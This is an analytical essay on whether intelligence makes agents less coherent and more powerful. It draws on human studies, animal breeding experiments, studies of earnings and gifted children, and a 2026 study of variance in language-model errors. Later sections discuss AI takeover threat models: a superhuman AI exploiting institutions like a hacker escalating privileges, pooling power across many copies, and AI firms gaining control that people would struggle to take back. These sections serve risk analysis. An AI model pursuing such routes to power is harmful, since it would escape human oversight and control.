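Human data are weak evidence against the claim that intelligence makes people less coherent. Intelligence correlates positively with consistent choice and patience, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, in studies from several countries using various methods. Its link with attention control is stronger but harder to interpret. None of the evidence covers incoherence in the fullest sense, such as a person whose career, marriage and principles conflict.

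Burks and colleagues explain their results in a way that doesn't depend on having a brain. They suggest that people perceive the value of an option with some error, that the error grows as options become more complex, and that it grows more slowly for people with greater cognitive skill. A sure $10 today is easy to evaluate, while a lottery or a payment next month is harder. People who judge the harder options more accurately will make more consistent choices. If people also dislike options they can't judge well, those with greater skill will be more willing to wait.

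This mechanism would work in any system that estimates values imperfectly. Suppose an agent compares options worth 10 and 9, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the worse option about 24 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent if the standard deviation falls to 0.5. Greater ability would then make a machine's choices more consistent, as it seems to do for people.

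But that gain depends on the agent facing the same choices. If the more precise agent moves on to options worth 10 and 9.5, it again picks the worse one 24 per cent of the time. Everyone in the experiments faced problems of similar difficulty, but in ordinary life abler people often take on harder work, and developers will give more capable machines harder work too. A superhuman AI could therefore be far more consistent than any person on the problems people face and still contradict itself often on the harder problems it was built to solve.

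The limits on attention are more specific to brains, since a machine might run many streams of attention at once. The conflict between stability and flexibility would return only where those streams share something they can't duplicate, such as a single robot body or a decision that one stream must make for all of them. Better estimates would not resolve that conflict or reconcile aims that are truly opposed. An agent that wants both to finish a proof and to attend a wedding may know exactly how valuable each is and still have to give one up.

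## Trade-offs in animal brains and under selective breeding

Studies of people compare similar minds, so they can't show what happens when a mind changes a great deal. Species differ far more than people do, and breeders can push a trait beyond anything in the starting population. In several breeding experiments, animals selected for bigger brains or faster learning did worse in some other way. The harms researchers found were mostly to digestion, growth, fertility or lifespan, but few of them checked whether behaviour became less orderly.

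### What a better brain costs an animal

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, put its share at 60 per cent in newborns, who depend on their mothers for food. A large head also makes birth dangerous, because the mother's pelvis must be narrow enough for efficient walking. Babies could be born with smaller brains and finish growing later, but a longer childhood was very risky for hunter-gatherers.

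Natural selection favours a larger brain only while the extra descendants it brings outweigh these disadvantages. In an invented example, an animal divides 100 units of food between its brain and the rest of its body, and its success is the square root of one amount plus the square root of the other. An even split gives the highest success, 14.14. Moving 10 units from the body to the brain adds 0.67 for the brain and subtracts 0.75 for the body, so success falls by only half a per cent. Moving 40 units instead adds 2.4 and subtracts 3.9, so success falls by almost 11 per cent.

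The larger shift is four times as big as the smaller one but causes about 20 times the loss. A trade-off can therefore be almost undetectable within a species, whose members are all near the best split, but severe for an animal well outside that range. Winder and colleagues projected the same pattern for birds that raise more chicks than their species normally does.

Bostrom and Sandberg turn this reasoning into a test for proposals to improve people, such as a drug for better memory. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if the change would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed, as when a brain that burns more calories would once have raised the risk of starvation but would now suit many people. People may also want something that doesn't help them leave descendants, such as more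 mathematical talent than survival ever required. Or engineers may have materials that living things cannot make. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water with fairly weak chemical forces, so animals were never likely to evolve high-performance silicon chips, however useful chips would have been.

All of these answers apply to AI. A machine runs on electricity, its makers judge it by their own goals, and it is made of silicon. So although evolution never produced an animal cleverer than a human, that is weak evidence that a cleverer machine must have some matching defect.

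But Bostrom and Sandberg say the answer about materials works only if evolution had no other way to get the same result. Evolution couldn't make silicon chips, but that doesn't explain why people can hold only a few items in working memory if neurons could have held 20. When nobody can explain why an ability is missing, the ability may have a hidden drawback, and a machine would have the same drawback if it comes from the task and not from the neurons.

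Animals can also lack an ability that would have no hidden drawback. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well: nothing selects for better learning, the population lacks the genetic variation needed for selection, or the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Selection can also be too slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a human mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent would take about 230,000 years, most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half the population.

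### When more focus makes performance worse

Some abilities have a best level even when building them takes no resources. Suppose a woman picks berries more slowly as a bush empties, so that after t minutes she has gathered a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of it. The next bush is a five-minute walk away, so her overall rate is that share divided by t + 5.

| Minutes at each bush | Share of the bush picked | Bushes' worth of berries per hour |
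|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 2.9 | 82% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 4.0 |

A forager does best if she leaves a bush when her picking rate there has dropped to her average rate for the whole trip, including walking time. Leaving earlier or later lowers that average. The same calculation applies to anyone deciding when to abandon an approach to a problem, stop collecting information or stop interviewing job candidates.

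If focus has a best level, drugs that prolong it should help people who give up too soon but do little for people who already persist long enough, or even harm them. Some results fit this. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues found that amphetamine helped low scorers but hurt high scorers on a puzzle that involved finding a word linking three others. Having less room to improve can't explain why the high scorers got worse. However, these drugs have effects besides prolonging focus, and one of those could be responsible.

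Machines also have to decide when to give up, though the best time may differ. If the bushes are only half a minute apart, the picker should leave each one after about 1.1 minutes, and she then gathers almost three times as much per hour. A machine that can switch tasks quickly should also leave each task sooner. It might look restless and scattered to a person watching while it got much more done.

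Human distractibility may also be suited to dangers that most people no longer face. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that hunter-gatherers had to notice predators and enemies while attending to something else, and had little use for intense concentration. Strong focus still has this drawback in the laboratory, where people with high working-memory capacity often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore. A machine could run a separate process to monitor for such signals while it focused on a task.

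### Guppies bred for larger brains

The best-known attempt to breed animals for bigger brains used guppies, small freshwater fish. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes how researchers started with three populations of 75 pairs and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length.

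*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reported that after two generations of selective breeding, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent bigger than in the small-brained lines. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. But guts were about 20 per cent smaller in large-brained males and 8 per cent smaller in large-brained females, and large-brained fish produced about 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood.

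These trade-offs fit the "expensive-tissue hypothesis", which holds that an animal can support a larger brain only by using less energy elsewhere, for example on its gut. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped propose the hypothesis, was still wary of extending the result beyond guppies. She said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that species may support large brains through a variety of trade-offs, and that she wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

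The benefit of the larger brains is less certain than the costs. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the experiment showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females descended from the seventh generation learned in a test. The rewarded choice in that test was repeatedly swapped. The larger brains may have helped with only some tasks, though the test gave no sign that they made the fish worse at keeping track of a changing goal.

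### Flies and wasps bred for learning

Breeders can also select for learning ability itself, without selecting for any particular change in the brain. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations of flies for 51 generations in conditions that favoured learning. The flies sampled two fruit jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they chose where to lay eggs when neither jelly contained quinine, and the experimenters kept the eggs from the jelly that hadn't been bitter. These populations came to learn better than unselected ones.

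Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the populations with improved learning competed less well for scarce food. The experimenters had selected for learning in adults, so the disadvantage appeared before the flies had used the improved ability.

Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, ran the reverse test. They kept 24 fly populations and, in half of them, raised every other generation on food with a quarter of the usual nutrients, breeding from the flies that developed fastest. After 35 generations, those populations survived better on poor food, but their learning scores were about 30 per cent lower than the others' (about 0.15, compared with 0.22). Poor smell can't explain the lower scores on this odour-based test, because the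 flies with lower scores avoided the odours more strongly. They were also smaller and had developed faster, which may have left less material for building a brain.

Kolss and Kawecki also selected half of the populations on each diet for learning, to see whether selection could improve both traits together. This selection had no detectable effect, so the experiment couldn't answer that question. There is a similar trade-off between learning and long life. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred to live longer learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age.

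An experiment on parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in fly pupae, contrasts with these results. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, let wasps feed on a blue or yellow background for an hour and tested a day later which colour they preferred. After ten generations of breeding from the quick learners, the average learning score had risen from 23 to 34. This corresponds to an increase from about 62 to about 67 per cent in how often the wasps chose the rewarded colour, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

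Liefting and colleagues found no significant reduction in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or fertility, and no change in brain size. But the selected wasps died at an estimated 1.22 times the rate of the others, and the data fit anything from a 12 per cent lower death rate to a 69 per cent higher one. So the experiment rules out a very large loss of lifespan from a small improvement, but not a moderate loss.

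In the experiments on guppies, flies and wasps, better learning did not come with the same loss in every species. The guppies had less gut tissue, the fly larvae competed less well, and the wasps showed no detectable loss. This suggests that the trade-offs depend on how each animal is built and what it can most easily give up.

### Young chimpanzees and briefly shown numbers

Researchers have also claimed a trade-off based on comparisons between humans and chimpanzees. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa tested chimpanzees' memory by briefly showing numerals on a touchscreen, then covering them with white squares that the animals had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 80 per cent of trials right, while university students managed about 40 per cent. Shortening the display made the students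 much less accurate but hardly affected Ayumu.

Matsuzawa has since proposed that human ancestors lost this kind of memory as they gained language. If so, language, a great mental strength in humans, came with a loss that people can still measure.

But Ayumu had practised the task for a long time and the students had not. In 2009 Silberberg and Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and their accuracy came to match his. With practice, humans and chimpanzees may therefore hardly differ, in which case there is no loss to explain. Even a real difference would be weak evidence of a trade-off, because the two species have evolved separately for millions of years and differ in many other ways.

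A computer can store the positions of a thousand numerals and also process language, so the two abilities are not inherently incompatible. If the human brain did trade one for the other, it was probably because both needed the same limited tissue.

A more famous human case is Solomon Shereshevskii, whose apparently limitless memory the psychologist Alexander Luria described in 1968. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at recognising faces because he remembered every change of expression, so a face never looked the same twice. One explanation is that forgetting detail helps people see what stays constant. A machine could avoid the problem by keeping both the full record and a summary, provided it could select the right one to use.

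### Self-control in 36 species

If cleverer animals were less coherent, species with larger brains should be worse at controlling their impulses. In 2014 MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly birds and mammals, on two tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the opening instead of grabbing straight at the visible food. In the other, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search in the new place instead of the old one.

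Species with larger brains did better, which is the opposite of the trend in Sohl-Dickstein's ratings of living creatures. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of performance, ahead of brain size relative to body size.

Critics have questioned both the prediction and the tasks. In 2016 Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which did about as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains. Neurons are tightly packed in bird brains, so the number of neurons may matter more than brain volume. That would weaken the claim about brain size but not the link between self-control and ability, because crows and ravens are also good at solving problems. A more serious objection is that an animal may fail the tube task for reasons other than poor self-control, such as never having met transparent objects or being hungrier than the others.

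The tasks also measure only a small part of coherence. An ape that reaches round a tube has pursued one goal for a few seconds, which is little evidence of whether its goals are consistent over a year. But the tasks measure behaviour, whereas the expert survey collected only opinions, and the results don't support the idea that more capable species are more impulsive.

### Breeding past the original range

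None of the experiments on learning improved it far beyond what the species could already do. Plant and poultry breeders have changed other traits much more. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, measured the oil in 163 ears of one variety of maize. They averaged a little under 5 per cent, and the oiliest had about 6 per cent. He and his successors then planted seed from the oiliest ears of each generation. After about a hundred generations the high-oil line averaged roughly 20 per cent, more than three times as much as the best ear in the original sample. A second line, bred for low oil, could not fall much further once it approached zero.

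Selection can move a trait this far without any new gene versions. Suppose 100 genes each add one unit of oil if a plant has the favourable version, and each plant has an even chance of having it. Plants will average 50 units, with a standard deviation of 5, so nearly all of them will fall between 35 and 65. A plant with all 100 favourable versions would be 10 standard deviations above average and would occur by chance about once in 10³⁰ plants, but selection can bring those versions together over many generations. The observed range is therefore a poor guide to the limit.

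Human intelligence also depends on a very large number of genetic differences, each with a small effect. By the same reasoning, the most intelligent person who has ever lived probably falls well short of what human biology allows, unless constraints such as head size at birth limit intelligence first.

The high-oil maize had lower yields and smaller kernels with less starch. Breeding chickens for meat had more serious side effects. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues gave the same feed to a commercial strain from 2005 and to two strains left unselected since 1957 and 1978. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 birds about 1.8 and the 2005 birds about 4.2. The hearts and legs of commercial birds did not keep up with their increased weight. In a 2008 study of British flocks by Knowles and colleagues, more than a quarter of the birds walked poorly at about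 40 days old, and about 3 per cent could hardly walk.

Chickens' weight went far beyond its old range, but the parts of the body that support it did not strengthen in proportion. A healthy chicken in 1957 had legs strong enough for its body because birds with weak legs had left fewer descendants. Breeders removed much of this selection against weak legs by choosing parents mainly for growth, so the leg problems were partly a result of what they selected for. Kapell and colleagues reported in 2012 that leg disorders had become less common in commercial lines after 25 years of selection for leg health as well as growth.

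AI developers also select strongly for what they can measure. If training neither rewarded nor checked coherence over long periods, it could fall behind as other abilities grew, like the chickens' legs. But if customers pay for tasks that take weeks, coherence is more like the chickens' weight, because developers select for it directly. The breeding experiments can't show which comparison is better, but they suggest that side effects are most likely in traits that aren't selected for.

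### Which of these costs a machine would share

The limit that the birth canal puts on head size doesn't apply to machines. They also don't have to divert energy from a gut or from eggs, as guppies do, though their owners still have to buy electricity. The time spent growing up is a partial exception, because training a large AI model can take months. But developers can copy the finished model thousands of times, while every human child has to start from the beginning, so developers can afford to spend far more on training one model than any parent could spend on raising one child.

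A superhuman AI would still have limited computation, because any physical system can do only so much in a given time. It would also still have to decide when to stop searching. The berry picker's rule depends on diminishing returns and on the time and energy needed to move to the next bush, and both conditions also apply to a program looking for a proof or a new drug. Faster hardware changes the best stopping point but doesn't remove the need to choose one.

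Objectives would also still conflict in a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of brain tissue. A superhuman AI running a hospital might find ways to treat patients both faster and more safely than any human manager could. Once it had found all of them, treating patients any faster would mean accepting more risk, as it does for a human manager.

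## Intelligence and power among humans and between species

The most intelligent humans are not the most powerful, so a superhuman AI might have little influence even if it had no weaknesses to offset its strengths. But chimpanzees, which are stronger than people for their size, survive only where people leave them enough forest, and machines could put humans in the same position.

### The argument from powerless geniuses

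*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) makes the argument from human geniuses. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

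The definition doesn't quite imply this, because it covers a wide range of environments and Stalin exercised his power from one position, at the head of the Soviet state. Judging his intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense would also require knowing how well he would have done as, say, a shopkeeper in Peru or a junior engineer. But Patel is right that a person's power depends on much more than their own mind.

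Patel argues that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. He guesses that extreme power may correlate less with this skill than with height. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training it to write better code does much to develop them.

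Patel finds that intelligence is more closely linked to power in groups than in individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel says that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes. The national figures are weaker evidence than they look, because many countries have poor data and wealth pays for schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and that no single AI will outthink everyone.

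One reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that intelligence can matter a lot even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks matter too. Another bet that Trump would have been worse at winning power with ten more IQ points, because a candidate who pauses to think looks weak on television. Neither offered data, but researchers have tested similar claims by studying earners and managers.

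### Ability among top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of about 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19 with their wages over 11 years centred on age 40. Average ability rose strongly with pay over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also didn't explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament.

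Luck could produce this plateau even if ability helps at every level. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the result with a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, in which early success makes later success more likely. Moderately able people far outnumber the most able, and those who get a lucky start can do just as well. Suppose 10 per cent of 100 brilliant people reach the top, and 1 per cent of 10,000 moderately able people do. The brilliant people are ten times as likely to get there, but 100 of the 110 people at the top are only moderately able.

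*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary draft, found no plateau among Finnish men, using military test scores and earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked very similar below the top tenth of earners, but in Finland ability then rose more steeply. The top 1 per cent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile for ability, 12 points above men at the 90th percentile for earnings, and 29 per cent of them had the highest of the test's nine grades. A personality test covering traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation gave a curve of much the same shape.

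Terviö later published a larger study with Bratsberg and Rogeberg, covering more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, and hardly any had the lowest scores. Some men with high scores earned very little.

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* suggests that ability may matter more late in a career, and that the Swedish data were still rising 20 years after men started work. Career stage is unlikely to be the whole answer, because Terviö chose the same age range as the Swedish study. Terviö considers whether the two countries separate earnings from capital income differently, or whether future top earners in Sweden put less effort into the test, but settles on neither.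 Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that the Swedish top 1 per cent was only about 590 men. Chance could therefore account for some of the slight dip, but hardly for a plateau across the top tenth.

The disagreement matters less to the argument about geniuses than it first appears. If ability and earnings correlated at 0.4 and both followed bell curves, the top 1 per cent of earners would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is close to what both sides found. If power were related to intelligence in the same way, the most powerful of 100 million people would have an expected IQ of about 134, and more than a million of the others would be cleverer. The absence of physicists from the top of government is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link between intelligence and power.

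If that correlation of 0.4 held beyond the human range, an agent 14 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 5.6 above average in power, about level with the most powerful of the 100 million. This figure is unreliable, since no IQ score that high has a defined meaning. But even a weak positive correlation implies more power for a superhuman machine, and predicting otherwise requires evidence that the slope flattens or turns down.

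### Gifted children forty years later

Ability can look unimportant among people who are all able, because their scores vary so little. The best test of whether ability stops mattering above some level is therefore a large group with very high scores. In the American study of precocious youth that Kell and Wai used, people within the top 1 per cent were more likely to have doctorates and patents the higher their childhood scores were. In 1992 Camilla Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of such a group on 37 educational measures, and the top quarter did meaningfully better on more than 90 per cent of them.

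Medical Xpress (2016) reports similar results for a second group, 259 students from another talent search who all scored in the top 0.01 per cent for their age. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent were tenured professors and 9 per cent held a patent. The shares with doctorates and patents were lower than in the first top 0.01 per cent group, but well above those among people who had scored only in the top 1 per cent.

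Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed 1,650 people from the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning for four decades. According to the abstract in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2015), they produced 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents. The abstract also reports that 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies.

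The 2.3 per cent is about 38 people, so most of the group never ran anything large. But even if 100,000 of America's roughly 160 million workers were executives of this kind, the rate in the gifted group would be more than 30 times the national rate. Ability may not explain all of that difference, because parents who enter a child for a talent search probably have more money and education than most. The results are good evidence that achievement keeps rising with ability among very able people, but weaker evidence about power, because many mathematicians may not want it.

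### When followers can't understand the leader

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that people follow someone cleverer than they are only if they can still understand her. Intelligence could therefore stop helping a leader for a reason unrelated to her competence. In Simonton's model, a leader can influence people up to one standard deviation less intelligent than she is, while anyone more intelligent is a potential critic. Her overall influence is the share of the group within that range below her minus the share above her.

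| Leader's intelligence, in SDs above the group's average | Share she can influence | Share of potential critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

In theory, leaders are rated most highly when their IQ is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points, above their group's average. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. The managers took an IQ test, and their subordinates, peers and superiors rated their leadership. Antonakis and colleagues expected the ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124 and found a peak at about 120, close enough to fit the theory. The British Psychological Society reports that the decline was statistically significant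 only beyond an IQ of 128, and that the cleverest managers used good leadership methods less but did not use harmful ones more.

These are ratings of leaders rather than measures of their results. Antonakis, quoted by the University of Lausanne, expects very clever leaders to have fewer problems in strategic roles, where people judge them on whether they meet targets. Simonton's research on American presidents is consistent with this, since more brilliant presidents tended to perform better in office but win election by narrower margins.

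Taken literally, the model implies that a vastly superhuman AI would have no followers. But it assumes that a leader can't simplify her message without seeming condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if everyone accepted a simplified message, comprehension would no longer matter and influence would not fall as intelligence rose. A manager has to give a whole department one speech, while an AI can explain the same plan differently to each person. One of Patel's readers imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually. Another replied that such an AI would still have trouble proving that a particular person had approved what it did, so its reach could grow faster than its accountability.

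### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

Human intelligence came long before most human power, which complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in his book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He also thinks the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with people becoming innately smarter.

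Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Before anyone farmed, people had settled Australia, Siberia and the Americas and hunted animals as large as mammoths, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But an unarmed person alone in a forest is no match for an adult chimpanzee. The guns, cages and chainsaws that give people power over chimpanzees came from thousands of inventors, few of whom could have made much progress without earlier inventions.

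In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for the mental difference behind this by giving the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. In social tests, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that.

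The result suggests that young humans are not much better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but much better at learning from others. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the children had an experimenter of their own species and the apes did not, which could have lowered the apes' social scores. The study also provides little evidence about adults, who can reason about the physical world in ways that no chimpanzee can, perhaps because other people have taught them how.

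Chapman's objection shows that individual cleverness isn't enough to give a species power, but not that intelligence is unimportant, since the capacity for culture is itself a cognitive ability. When researchers raised chimpanzees in human homes, the chimpanzees picked up a little human culture but never began to add to it.

A small difference in that capacity can have enormous effects after a long delay. Suppose each generation of a species passes on 95.1 per cent of what it knows and adds another 5 per cent. Knowledge then grows by 0.1 per cent per generation, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime. After 12,000 generations, or about 300,000 years, the species knows roughly 160,000 times as much as it did at the start, and about half of that growth has come in the last 17,000 years. If each generation passed on only 94.9 per cent, the species would slowly lose its knowledge. Real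 history was less steady, but the example shows how people could have had the necessary intelligence long before they became powerful.

Machines wouldn't need as long as humans did to build up knowledge. A language model learns from text that people took thousands of years to write, and every copy starts with everything the model has learned. But some human skills have never been written down, and new knowledge often depends on experiments. If a drug trial takes five years, a thousand copies of a model still have to wait five years for the result, though they can then share it instantly.

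### Why the two comparisons disagree

People differ much less in ability than in money, allies and authority. Suppose that an agent's power is its ability multiplied by the resources it controls, and that people's abilities typically differ from the median by about 15 per cent and their resources by a factor of about 4.5. Doubling anyone's ability would then double that person's power, but ability and power would correlate at only about 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, because resources vary so much more than ability.

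A machine added to this population with median resources and 100 times the median ability would be more powerful than all but about one person in 900. In a country of 100 million, more than 100,000 people would have more power than the machine, and the most powerful person would have about 4,700 times the median power. But 50 copies of the machine, each with median resources, would together have more power than that person if they could combine their power without loss.

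The same rule therefore implies that some human geniuses will be powerless and that one animal species will dominate the others. The rule is a simplification because some projects fail through bad luck, however able the people behind them are. It also holds resources fixed, although an able machine could invest some of them to get more.

Several of Patel's readers made the same point without the arithmetic. One asked whether he was extrapolating too far from differences between humans, since the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between a person and a lion. Another argued that people depend on each other because they are similar in ability, whereas a superintelligent AI could divide a task among new copies of itself. A third said that a single AI is in effect a group, because it can copy itself and transfer memories between the copies.

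Power among humans also depends on institutions. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* compares much of this power to holding a key. A billionaire can move a fortune with a signature because banks will honour only that signature. A cleverer person can't get the same power by thinking harder, though she might find an unintended way in, as a hacker does. The essay suggests that probably no individual has ever made a sudden, enormous gain in power this way, but that a machine far cleverer than everyone around it probably could.

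Early humans didn't have to get past banks, passwords or courts to gain power over chimpanzees. A superhuman AI would have to deal with all of these, so the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out an obstacle that could slow it down or stop it. Chimpanzees also didn't build humans, and had no chance to test them first or switch them off.

### What each comparison supports

Judging by the human data, an AI somewhat cleverer than the best people would probably not gain control of much just by being clever if it worked alone and depended on others for money and permission. Most of the gifted children didn't either. Taking over a government, for example, would require many people to cooperate, and most of them would have reasons to refuse. The human data become a poor guide as the gap in ability grows, and a worse one if the AI runs as thousands of cooperating copies.

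The comparison with chimpanzees is about populations. A population that is much better than another at learning, sharing what it learns and acting together can end up deciding the other's fate without being hostile to it. Humans took hundreds of thousands of years to reach that position, so the comparison gives no timetable for AI, and it doesn't show that a single machine could reach it alone.

Patel's automated firms fall between the two cases. Each AI in such a firm might have no more personal power than Trevithick had, while the firms together control a growing share of production. They wouldn't need to seize that control, because customers would pay them and governments would sign contracts with them. As another of his readers pointed out, the institutions that make AI more capable are also the ones that put it to work in the economy, the media and defence. People could refuse to give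 AI authority in these areas, or take it back later, but taking it back would become harder once they relied on the firms for food, electricity and defence.

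## Experiments on how language models' errors vary

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thirty times, each time with no memory of its earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person, a crow or a company. In January 2026 Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used this to replace the 2023 survey's opinions with measurements. They tested whether a model that fails tends to fail the same way each time, as a system pursuing a wrong goal would, or differently each time. The paper was published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

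### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The experiments divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

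Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A, written as (1, 0, 0, 0). The answer B is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is off by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. If a model answers B with probability p and A otherwise, its average squared error is 2p. Its average answer is (1 − p, p, 0, 0), which is off by p in two places, so bias² is 2p². The variance is the remainder, 2p − 2p², and dividing it by the average squared error, 2p, gives an error-incoherence of 1 − p.

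If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs on a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its rate of right answers, so the score rises as the model improves. A model that errs 40 per cent of the time scores 0.6, while one that errs 1 per cent of the time scores 0.99, even though the second is far more reliable.

A model's error-incoherence over a whole test depends mostly on whether its errors are concentrated on particular questions. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent on a test of 100 questions. One always fails the same ten questions with the same wrong answers, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0. The other has a 10 per cent chance of making its favourite mistake on every question, which gives it 0.9. The measure is useful because it distinguishes models that have the same ordinary test score. But a repeated error doesn't necessarily come from a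 wrong goal. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time, and the measure counts this as bias.

The main results use a score based on logarithms instead of squares, which penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. If models answered only with a letter, over 99.9 per cent of the error of the model that errs 40 per cent of the time would count as variance under this score, compared with 60 per cent under squared error. Hägele and colleagues let the leading models express doubt by asking them to give a probability for each option. They found similar trends with both scores, but, as the example shows, the level of error-incoherence depends heavily on the score, so the trends are better evidence than the levels.

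### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. All of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer.

Two of the tasks, GPQA and MMLU, were multiple-choice tests. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, from which Hägele and colleagues drew 5,700 questions. In the third task, SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 faults in real software, and automatic tests check each fix. The fourth was a set of safety questions about a model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. On one of these questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked that example because it was among the most variable.

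Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or fault. For most of the multiple-choice work, the model made three attempts after reading each of ten different sets of sample questions, so some of the variation came from the samples rather than from chance. A check with 100 attempts by o3-mini suggested that the estimates stabilize at around 30 attempts.

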